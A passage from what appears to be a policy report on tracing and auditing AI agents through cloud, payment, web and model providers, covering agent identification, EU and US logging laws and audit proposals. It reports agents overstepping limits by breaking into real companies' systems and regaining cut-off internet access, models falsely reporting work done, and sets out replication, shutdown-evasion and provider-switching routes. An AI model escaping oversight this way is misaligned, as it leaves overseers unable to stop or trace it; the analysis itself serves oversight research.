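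The case is back before the district court. The appeals court did not decide whether the law requires agents to identify themselves, so for now identification depends largely on what sites and agent companies stand to gain from it.

### Why an agent might prefer to stay unsigned

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves partly so that it can refuse them, and an agent company that expects a refusal has little reason to sign. Suppose sites admit signed agents on 30% of visits, and recognise and block unsigned ones on 60%. Unsigned agents then complete the other 40% of their visits, so even an honest company does better by not signing unless sites admit signed agents on more than 40% of visits.

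Sites that block every agent they recognise give developers a reason to avoid recognition. Sites could weaken this incentive by detecting more unsigned agents, but stricter checks would also turn away more people. Admitting more signed agents would be cheaper and would give sites better records. For example, a shop could let signed agents browse freely and ask the customer to confirm each order.

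### Shutting out independent agents

Even if most large companies sign their agents' requests, small developers may not benefit. For example, a volunteer might build an agent that helps blind people shop online and signs every request correctly, but a shop that has never heard of it might admit only agents from five large companies. The volunteer cannot negotiate with thousands of shops. If the shops leave the choice to an infrastructure company that protects their sites, that company's list could exclude the agent from all of them at once. The company might also sell services to the agents on its list.

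One reply is that certification could be open and free, as it became for web encryption. A site that offers an encrypted connection needs a certificate showing that it controls its domain name. Many small sites went without one because certificates cost money and took work to install. The non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically in 2015, and encryption became normal even for personal websites. Chan and colleagues proposed free certification of agent identifiers for a similar reason.

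Web Bot Auth already has much of this openness. The volunteer needs a web address and a key file, but doesn't have to pay a certifier or get anyone's approval. Sites confirm the address through the same kind of certificate that Let's Encrypt issues for free.

The comparison is weaker for admission. A browser accepts any valid certificate from a recognised issuer, whether or not the browser's maker likes the website, but a shop can reject an agent whose signature is valid. Free certification removes the cost of proving an agent's identity without obliging anyone to deal with the agent.

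Sites could instead admit unknown agents under limits and block them only for misconduct. A shop might allow each new address ten requests a minute and raise the limit after a month without complaints. This would let the volunteer in, but like any rule that makes entry easier for newcomers, it would also make it easier for banned operators to return under new addresses. An operator with 100 addresses could also make 1,000 requests a minute.

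The IETF's working group is also considering a way for bots to authenticate without revealing who they are. The agenda for its July meeting gave this proposal 40 minutes, the same as signatures (IETF, 2026). Anonymous authentication could make it harder for a shop to favour particular companies. It would also remove the main thing a signature gives an investigator, which is the name of a company to contact.

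## Whether agents can replace the services they depend on

A model provider, cloud company or payment network that refuses to serve an agent achieves little if the agent can get the same service elsewhere. Researchers have studied the extreme case, autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computers and money, starts copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. An agent that could do this would no longer need its operator or its model provider. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each named this ability in their policies on dangerous capabilities.

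### RepliBench and its results in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built *RepliBench* (2025) to test this ability. *RepliBench* breaks autonomous replication into four parts and tests each separately, in 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks (a diagram in the announcement shows 86). AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies.

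| Part | What the tasks covered | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a copy of the model | Copying a model's files to another server despite security measures | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining computers and money | Renting servers, handling cryptocurrency, raising money and passing a customer identity check | Models did well with servers and cryptocurrency and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed the identity check completely |
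| Starting copies on new computers | Installing working copies across a network, each able to repeat the process | Models struggled |
| Keeping control of those computers | Holding on to access for long periods without coming back under human control | Models struggled |

AISI tested seven models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when the hardest versions were used. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). An agent can try many times to rent a server, but a bank that has rejected an applicant once may not consider a second application.

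The tests are better at ruling out replication than at showing that it is possible. A model that can't do one of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do each task separately may still fail to do them all in order. If it succeeded at each of the four parts 60% of the time, it would complete the whole sequence in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). A failure also does not always mean that the model lacked the ability. Some models refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated, and others stopped early or reported work they had not done.

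### Evidence since RepliBench

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%. Models were still best at obtaining computers and money, and weakest at starting copies of themselves and keeping control of machines. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent must complete many steps in sequence without being detected. In August 2025, METR similarly concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication.

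Those results are more than a year old, and the models involved in the July 2026 intrusion were considerably more capable. OpenAI's agents were not trying to replicate, but in real companies' systems they did several of the things that RepliBench measures. They obtained outside storage and computers, and regained internet access after OpenAI had cut it off. No model in RepliBench passed the identity check, but OpenAI's agents did not need to pass one because they used existing customers' accounts.

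The agents still depended on OpenAI for the model. When a large share of the runs ended on 12 July, those agents stopped, however many credentials and machines they had collected. To continue without OpenAI, they would have needed the model's files and enough hardware to run them. The largest open-weight models take up more than a terabyte, and if OpenAI's are of similar size, copying one over a one-gigabit connection would take over two hours. A company can easily detect such a transfer if it has set up an alert and someone responds to it.

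### METR's argument about shutdown

If an agent escaped with a working copy of its model, ending a run in one company's data centre would not stop it. In 2023, METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities to acquire resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new challenges. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a scenario in which agents outside anyone's control earn money, buy computing power with it and run more copies of themselves. METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email scams would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

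METR also concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down such agents if they were spread over many hidden groups of computers. But it gave the scenario a lower priority in its own testing because large-scale replication requires many separate things to go wrong together, and because it thought measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt was more important.

One reply to the argument about shutdown is that authorities may not have to find every copy. Suppose a population of agents earns enough to increase its numbers by 20% a month. If companies and police then remove 10% of the copies each month, the population still grows by 8% a month (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08) and doubles in nine months. If they remove 20%, it shrinks by 4% a month (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Much of that removal could happen through routine business decisions, such as a cloud company closing an account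 after a complaint or a bank canceling a merchant's account. METR's conclusion is therefore stronger as a claim about eliminating the agents than as a claim about limiting their numbers. Nobody has good estimates of the growth rate or the removal rate.

Another reply is that human criminals can use the same models and have advantages that a rogue agent lacks, such as a legal identity and a bank account. Defences against fraud would work against both, and the agents would have to compete with the criminals for victims. This is a good reason to doubt that rogue agents would quickly dominate online crime. But police can stop a human criminal by arrest, and the fear of arrest deters others, whereas the only way to stop an agent with no operator is to cut off what it needs.

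### How open-weight models weaken the model provider's position

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an operator can avoid model providers without stealing a model. If the operator runs the open-weight model privately, no outside company has logs to search or an account to suspend.

The safeguards inside the model are also easier to remove. According to AISI, people can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. Some open-weight models need little modification to be misused. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software even with its safeguards in place.

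A rule against open-weight models would also block legitimate uses. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. Researchers can examine an open-weight model more closely than a hosted one, and a business can use one to process sensitive data without sending the data to anyone.

How much oversight is lost depends on how good the available models are. In 2023, an operator who gave up a hosted model had to accept a much worse one. On an average of four benchmarks calculated by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, the open model Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 points and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By SemiAnalysis's measure, open models closed that gap only in July 2024. They took about seven months to match GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

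### Three months or six to seven

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka looked for the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high as the open one on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

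On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI had found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Part of the difference comes from timing. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's files on 4 November, after Epoch's estimate. Raschka's figure was 64 days at that release and will grow daily until a better open model appears.

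Timing probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Epoch AI's own measures also show open models further behind in hacking than in general ability, where it put the average gap at four months in May 2026. AISI has suggested that such estimates vary because developers of open models may train more heavily for well-known benchmarks, and because their models may do worse on long tasks. Moonshot also measured its model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the files, as *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes. The best open model overall may therefore not be the best at hacking, although someone who has the files can try to train the ability back in.

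In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2's general ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, while its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February 2026, so it was closer to the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimates all put the gap at a matter of months, but they differ on whether it is larger for hacking.

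A model that is seven months behind can still do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Monitoring by the leading model providers therefore gives defenders some months in which most people can use a new ability only under a provider's observation. AISI notes that others call this period an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to repair software and strengthen other defences, but once it ends, an operator can avoid the provider's observation by switching models.

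### Resold access to hosted models

An operator can also keep using a closed model and hide behind someone else's account. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It explained that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

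A model provider has more oversight of resold access than of a privately run open-weight model. The provider still receives the prompts and can block a harmful request, even though the account belongs to the reseller or to someone whose key was stolen.

Resale also makes it harder to connect one conversation with another. A reseller may serve a hundred customers through one account, so that their activity appears to come from a single user, or it may serve one customer through many accounts. Because agents such as Codex resend the conversation with each request, the provider can often still follow a single task from start to finish, but it is much less likely to notice that the same person ran another suspicious task last week.

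If the model provider closes a reseller's account, it interrupts service to all the reseller's customers at once. That is useful against a reseller who serves mostly criminals, but some customers may be ordinary people who want a lower price or live in a country where the provider does not sell. The criminals can move to another reseller. Using a reseller is also risky for them, because the reseller can read and keep everything they send, including details of their victims. Police who seized the reseller's records might learn more about the attackers than they could from the model provider.

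### How a replacement creates a new dependency

Suppose a model provider bans an operator whose agents publish pages for pottery courses that don't exist, and the operator decides to run Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that this model has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator needs at least 19 chips to hold the model. In practice, the operator would use three machines with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, the 24 chips cost $34,560 for a 30-day month. Most fraudsters don't own such machines, so the operator rents them from a cloud provider.

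The operator now depends on a cloud provider that can switch off the machines, instead of a company that could read the prompts. The cloud provider would have little reason to switch them off until someone complained, and 24 chips are far too few for the November 2026 rule on remote access to apply.

The operator also has to recover the rent. If each fake course sells for $100, that takes 346 victims a month, any of whom can dispute the charge. An operator spending $50 a month on a hosted model needed only one victim. Replacing the model provider has therefore made the operator more dependent on payment companies and more visible to them.

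The next table shows how the new dependency varies with the replacement.

| Replacement for the banned account | New dependency | What the new supplier can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model hosted by another company | The new host | The prompts, the responses and the account |
| Large open-weight model on rented chips | A cloud provider | The account, the payments, hardware use and network addresses |
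| Large open-weight model on the operator's own chips | A chip seller, plus electricity and internet suppliers | The purchase, power use and network addresses |
| Small open-weight model on a home computer | An internet provider | Network addresses |
| Resold access to the original model | A reseller | Everything the operator sends |

Small models are the most troublesome case because switching to one brings in almost no new supplier. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year. An agent that writes fraudulent course pages doesn't need this year's best model, so a fraudster could run a small one instead of renting a model. The fraudster would still depend on the web host, the registrar and the payment company. An agent that needs the strongest model for a difficult attack has fewer choices.

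### Careless operators, malicious operators and agents acting alone

Careless operators have no reason to replace the services their agents depend on. They use well-known services under their own names, and they usually want to know when something goes wrong. The developers of ROME acted on their cloud provider's alerts, and Anthropic stopped its evaluations once it found that its models had attacked real companies. Every kind of oversight point works best with operators like these. The main difficulty is getting the right warning to someone who will act on it.

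A malicious operator can supply what models lacked in RepliBench. A person can open a bank account, pass an identity check, buy a computer and wait six months for a better open-weight model. Tests of what an agent can do alone are therefore weak evidence of what it can do with such an operator. The model provider is the easiest supplier to replace, and the operator can also leave web requests unsigned. But an operator who wants money needs a way to receive it, and one who wants to reach the public has to use websites the public visits.

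The third possibility is an agent that acts against its operator's wishes. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during a cybersecurity evaluation. The worst of these was one agent's attempt to add harmful code to open-source software. AISI knew of no real-world harm. Discussing a METR report on rogue deployments inside AI companies, the podcast host Wiblin traces the motive for them to training that rewards models for solving problems very aggressively, or at least for appearing to have solved them. If so, an agent might seize extra computers to finish a task, without wanting independence.

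Such an agent starts with its operator's credentials and machines, so it has little need for replacements until someone cuts it off. The operator, unlike a malicious one, then wants to stop the agent, as the providers do. The operator can revoke credentials, end runs, and tell other companies what to look for.

A malicious human operator who loses access to a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one, which is an almost complete substitute. But unless an agent built on a closed model can copy that model, it can continue elsewhere only by handing its task to a different one. A Claude agent could rent a server and leave instructions for Kimi, an open-weight model. Kimi might carry them out, but it was trained differently and may not share the agent's aims, so it might also refuse, misunderstand the task or pursue it in another way. An agent already running on an open-weight model can download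 an exact copy of that model and needs only the hardware to run it.

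## Laws, standards and proposals for auditing agents through their providers

Even when an agent depends on a service it cannot replace, the company that provides the service may be unable to help an investigator because it has deleted its records or cannot legally share them. Few laws deal with this directly. The EU has binding rules on the logs of some AI systems, but they apply to the organisations that build and use those systems, not to the cloud, payment and web companies the systems rely on. California and New York require reports of certain incidents. Most other measures are voluntary standards or proposals.

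### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has logging rules only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act places the logging duties on the developer that puts a system on the market, which it calls the "provider", and the organisation that uses the system in its work, which it calls the "deployer". The deployer corresponds to an agent's operator.

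*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks, let the developer follow the system after its release and let the operator monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, including the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. One developer of a hiring agent could probably comply by logging the contents of every form its agent filled in, and another by logging only that the agent had filled in a form.

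Developers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for operators. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Six months would have been too short to preserve the record of Anthropic's January break-in until August.

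Article 21, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to give a national authority access to the logs if the authority explains its reasons. Operators must also cooperate with authorities and report a serious incident immediately, first to the developer and then to the authorities.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

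Article 25(4) is where the Act comes closest to covering service providers. A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's developer what information, technical access and other help it will provide, as the European Commission's *Article 25* explains. The Act leaves the details to that contract. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes an exemption for suppliers that offer their products under a free and open-source licence. Article 25(4) also seems to leave out a website that an agent visits as any customer might, because the website's owner has not supplied anything to the developer.

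### What the authorities still don't learn

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act gives the people who oversee agents too little information. The company that trained the model knows most about its weaknesses, while the operator knows most about the circumstances in which the agent works. The developer who builds the agent has to design it so that people can oversee it, but the Act doesn't require the model company to disclose enough for the developer to do this well. The developer also has to specify oversight measures, but the Act doesn't clearly require the operator to carry them out.

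Authorities receive most of their information before a product goes on sale, but an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions people give it afterwards. Developers only have to report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link between it and their system. With an agent, the cause may lie in the model, an outside tool or the operator's settings, and different companies may hold the evidence for each. Gardhouse and colleagues consider tool suppliers the hardest case, because most of them fall outside the Act's main categories.

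It is also unclear which agents count as high-risk, since this depends on their intended use. In a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the other documents suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Two almost identical agents could therefore have different logging duties because their developers' documents differ.

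This criticism applies more to what authorities learn without asking than to what they could find out by asking. They can demand documents, inspect business premises without warning and, under certain conditions, examine source code. If a national authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about a model, it can ask the EU's AI Office for that information. The version of the Act in SpringLex (2024) gives the AI Office 30 days to supply what the Office considers relevant. Authorities can also ask other companies to restrict access to the API through which people reach a dangerous system. A service provider could therefore help stop an agent even if it had no duty to observe one.

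But an authority must first have a reason to ask, and in several of the 2026 incidents even the companies that held the records had not looked at them. The authorities also have few people who could examine such records. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many tasks besides agents. METR, which concentrates on the dangers of advanced agents, has about 30. Base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office runs from $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR.

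### Incident reports in California and New York

Two American state laws regulate the largest developers of advanced models, regardless of the models' intended use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

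Both deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to them on 20 July. If the intrusion had been reportable, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and New York's would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. Neither deadline would have led to an earlier discovery, which took nine days because nobody had examined the evidence.

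The intrusion may not have been reportable in California. SB 53 covers catastrophic harm and certain incidents that cause death or injury, but the intrusion caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, though not the hacking of its own package server, so it is debatable whether the exception for tests applies.

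Neither law covers the records of cloud, payment or web companies. A company such as Google, which both develops models and rents out computers, has to report on its models but not on what its cloud customers' agents do. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a focus on large developers may miss dangerous agents from small ones. Neither law requires an operator who runs an open-weight model on rented chips to report anything.

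A lawsuit may uncover more than an incident report does, because a court can order companies outside the case to produce relevant documents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The suit could reach records that the reporting laws do not, but it began four months after the intrusion, and some companies may have deleted their records by then.

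### Auditors, certificates and record formats

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. An auditor of OpenAI can examine whatever OpenAI agrees to show it, but the commitment gives it no right to inspect the records of a customer's web host or bank.

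Auditors can also give false assurance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Careless companies had good reason to want the certificate and could easily get it.

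The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary too, although a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. The code mentions tools for monitoring incidents and ways of identifying agents as possible safeguards, but companies decide whether these are suitable and necessary.

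AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's certification standard for agents, requires certified companies to log what their systems do and produce so that people can investigate incidents. It applies only to companies that want the certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, is preparing guidance rather than rules, and this work does not oblige companies to keep records. In early 2026 it asked industry how to secure agents and published a concept paper on using existing login and authorisation standards to identify agents and limit what each may do. In March it issued a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release.

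Companies also do not agree on what a record should look like. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) says that no widely adopted standard yet makes it possible to trace an agent's work. It proposes a signed record that links each finished piece of work, such as a change to a program, to logs of the agent sessions that produced it. The record must name an accountable person and the software that ran the agent, but naming the exact model is optional. Like any tamper-evident log, a signed record may still be incomplete or false. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, whose package server OpenAI's agents exploited in July. Their paper reports no results from using the proposed record.

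The table sorts these measures by legal force.

| Measure | Legal force | What it requires | Who sees the records | Does it cover cloud, payment and web companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | National authorities, on request | Not as such, though some suppliers must agree by contract to share information |
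| California's SB 53 | Binding | Incident reports within 15 days | State authorities | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | State authorities | No |
| Agreement by six US companies | Voluntary | Outside auditors by the end of 2026 | The auditor each company hires | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Safety frameworks and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office | No |
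| AIUC-1 | Voluntary | Logs of actions and outputs | The certifying auditor | Only if they seek certification for their own agents |
| Agentic process evidence | Proposal | Signed session logs tied to finished work | Whoever the operator allows | No |

### Systems outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes shared technical systems that would make agents easier to hold to account, whatever model they run on. The paper is much broader than the 2024 proposal for identifiers, monitoring and logs, which Chan also led. It compares training a model to behave well with training drivers, and the new infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras. The infrastructure would attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact with others, and detect and remedy harm.

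One way to shape interactions is to give agents' traffic separate channels. A shop could close such a channel if malicious instructions began to spread between agents, while people went on using the ordinary website. Another is to pause an agent and ask somebody to approve a doubtful action. Identity binding, incident reporting and rollback are most relevant to audits.

#### Identity binding

Identity binding establishes who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. The pottery teacher's bank could confirm the teacher's identity once and issue a credential for the agent to attach to its orders. The credential might show a registrar only that a real person is responsible, while a trusted intermediary keeps the teacher's name and releases it under agreed conditions.

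Chan and colleagues concede that people can strip identifying data from a message and may be able to remove a watermark. They also note that someone who breaks into the identity system could expose its users. They accept that binding will not suit every use of agents, because people who fear exposure may hesitate to report wrongdoing or express unpopular ideas.

Even an accurate name doesn't settle who is liable, because an employee may have started the agent, a manager may have reviewed its work, and their company may have bought it. Blycha and colleagues point out that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority. They propose a legal registry that would tie each agent to at least one identified person or company. This would help with operators who register, but those planning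 fraud would have little reason to register unless useful services refused unregistered agents.

#### Incident reporting

Model providers and cloud companies often cannot see the harm an agent does elsewhere. People and other agents that interact with the agent may notice more, and could report what happened. For an agent that runs on its operator's own computer, these reports may be the only source of information.

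Useful reports would be hard to find among the rest. If agents filed 10,000 reports a day and each took ten minutes to check, the work would require more than 200 people full time. Some reports would be false, like the murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. Attackers could also flood the system to distract investigators from a real incident. Requiring reporters to identify themselves would reduce spam, but might deter employees who want to report their own company. Companies also worry about their reputations. The paper suggests confidential reports, as in aviation, but expects that holding anyone accountable will require government action.

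A witness can report little about an anonymous agent beyond what it did and when. Incident reporting therefore works much better alongside agent identifiers or identity binding.

#### Rollback

Rollback means cancelling or reversing what an agent has done. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. If the pottery agent bought the wrong domain name and published the wrong page, the registrar could cancel the order, the bank could refund the charge and the host could remove the page. But nobody could recall a customer list that the agent had sent to a stranger.

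Sellers may resist rollback, because they can't plan around orders that customers might undo. It may also make people careless. A developer, for example, has less reason to prevent mistakes if somebody else pays to reverse them. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollback like insurance, where the user would pay a premium and a share of the cost. But rollback is useful even if only a few services offer it, whereas an agent identifier helps only where the other party can recognise it.

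### What companies will build by themselves

*What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a separate analysis by Chan for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that private companies have strong reasons to build most of these systems. People prefer agents they can control, so developers are likely to offer spending limits, previews and ways to undo mistakes. Website operators want to keep out malicious agents and admit profitable ones, so they are likely to support ways of recognising agents. Web Bot Auth and Google's payment protocol fit this prediction, since companies developed both without being legally required to.

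Chan sees only one gap that clearly needs government action. For an agent to present its user's official identity document, the government must give other companies a way to check that the document is genuine. This would cost relatively little in countries that already have digital identity documents.

Companies have weaker reasons to guard against failures that affect everyone at once. Suppose hundreds of shops use the same agent to manage their stock, and an attacker hides instructions for it on a supplier's website. Each shop would see only its own losses. To spot the attack early, companies would have to pool anonymised data, which competitors may be reluctant to do. Chan compares this with finance, where the US government created a council to monitor system-wide risks only after the 2008 crisis, and standardised emergency trading halts only after the 1987 crash.

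Chan recommends that governments watch for problems with security, fair treatment of different agents and compatibility between systems, and intervene further only if there is evidence of failure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* illustrates the risk of waiting with the system that directs traffic between internet networks, which spread widely without a way to verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally took it offline around the world. Networks have been slow to move to a safer version of the system.

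Records for outside investigators are less promising than Chan's general argument suggests. Customers want an agent that is cheap and obedient, while a good audit trail often benefits strangers the agent has harmed. A business may buy logs to supervise its own agents, but it gains little from making those logs easy for a victim's lawyer to use. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity also suggests that fair treatment is already a problem.

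### One audit request and three companies

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by how much governance the agents share. A company that governs all the agents can inspect every log. Organisations that share a marketplace can agree on rules for access. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so an investigator has to approach each company separately.

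Suppose the pottery teacher, who lives in Ghent, uses a hiring agent to find an assistant. On 3 March 2028 the agent posts an advertisement on a jobs website and pays €40 by card to promote it. The website shows the advertisement only to people under 30. In late April a 52-year-old potter complains to the Belgian authority that enforces the AI Act. The authority wants to know whether the agent or the teacher set the age limit.

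Hiring systems are high-risk, so the developer has to hand over the agent's log. The log shows that the agent submitted the advertisement at 14:05 UTC and paid a minute later, but not what it wrote in the form, so the authority turns to three other companies.

The model provider received the text of the form when the model proposed it. The provider supplied only the model, so the six-month rule for developers of high-risk systems does not apply to it. The authority could ask the AI Office for help, but that procedure covers information about the model, which may not include one customer's conversation. In any case, the provider deleted the conversation after 30 days, at the beginning of April.

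The jobs website has the form and a history of changes to it. The agent used the site through an ordinary browser, so the site's owner probably has no supply agreement with the agent's developer, and the AI Act's logging rules don't apply to the owner. The owner could help voluntarily, but EU data protection law requires it to have a legal basis for disclosing personal data and to disclose no more than necessary. The teacher's account also contains other people's applications. A cautious company would ask for a formal order under another law.

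The bank can confirm the payment, but its record contains only a card account, the website's name, €40 and a date. It has no advertisement number or reference to the agent's session. If the website sold 600 promotions at that price on 3 March, the date and amount would match all of them. The teacher's card number would narrow the 600 to one, but the authority would first need the right to ask the bank for it.

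The teacher could remove most of these obstacles by requesting the records from the website and the bank and passing them on. Suppose the website's history shows that somebody submitted the form at 15:05 Brussels time with no age limit and added one at 15:20. Brussels is an hour ahead of UTC in early March, so an investigator would have to convert the times to match the submission to the agent's log entry at 14:05. The agent's log has no action at 14:20, which suggests that the teacher added the limit by hand, unless the log is incomplete. The website's records can't show who added it, because the submission and the later change came from the same browser and login. A teacher who did add the limit would also have a reason not to request the records.

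If the model provider or the website were American, the US Stored Communications Act might be another obstacle for the authority. The Act generally prohibits companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing their contents without the user's consent or a suitable American order. It is unclear how far the Act covers conversations with a language model, and a company that is unsure has good reason to refuse.

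### Limiting access to the records

Making such requests easier would help the authority in Ghent, but it would also help a government find out who had used an agent to organise a protest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open who should be able to request identity information and under what conditions. Some arrangements would give investigators what they need without giving them access to every record.

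One proposal is to let an authority order a company to preserve a named account's records for a fixed time while a court decides whether to release them. American law already allows such orders for 90 days, with one renewal. In the Ghent case, an order by the end of March would have saved the model provider's copy of the form, and nobody would have read it before the court decided. Such orders should name an account and a short period, or they could turn into a general duty to store everyone's conversations.

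Requests could also have to meet a higher standard for more revealing information. The authority might need only a written explanation to obtain the time of an edit, but a prosecutor's approval for the name behind an account and a court order for the contents of a conversation. The authority often needs less information than it requests. The potter's complaint, for example, depends on one field in one form, and the jobs website could disclose that field's history without disclosing the applications. If the website kept a tamper-evident log, it could also prove that the entry was genuine without showing the other entries.

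The company could instead search its own records and return only an answer, as in the canary protocol for model providers. This protects other customers best, but it works poorly when the company is itself under investigation.

With a trusted intermediary, only the website would know what an account did and only the intermediary would know whose it was, so someone who broke into one of them would learn little. But the intermediary would hold many people's names, making it an obvious target for criminals and governments. Several competing intermediaries would be safer, though an investigator would then have to find the right one.

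Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that the AI Act already requires. That is reasonable for incident reports and summaries of how agents behave, which could reveal a pattern that no single company can see. A central store of raw logs would be much more dangerous, because it would show what millions of people had asked their agents to do.

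Whichever arrangement a government chooses, the people whose records it obtains need a way to object. A request may need to be secret at first, because a fraudster who learns of it can move the money. The authority could notify the account holder after a fixed delay, unless a judge extended the secrecy. Companies could also publish how many requests they received and refused, so that outsiders could notice if an authority that normally made 50 requests a year made 5,000.
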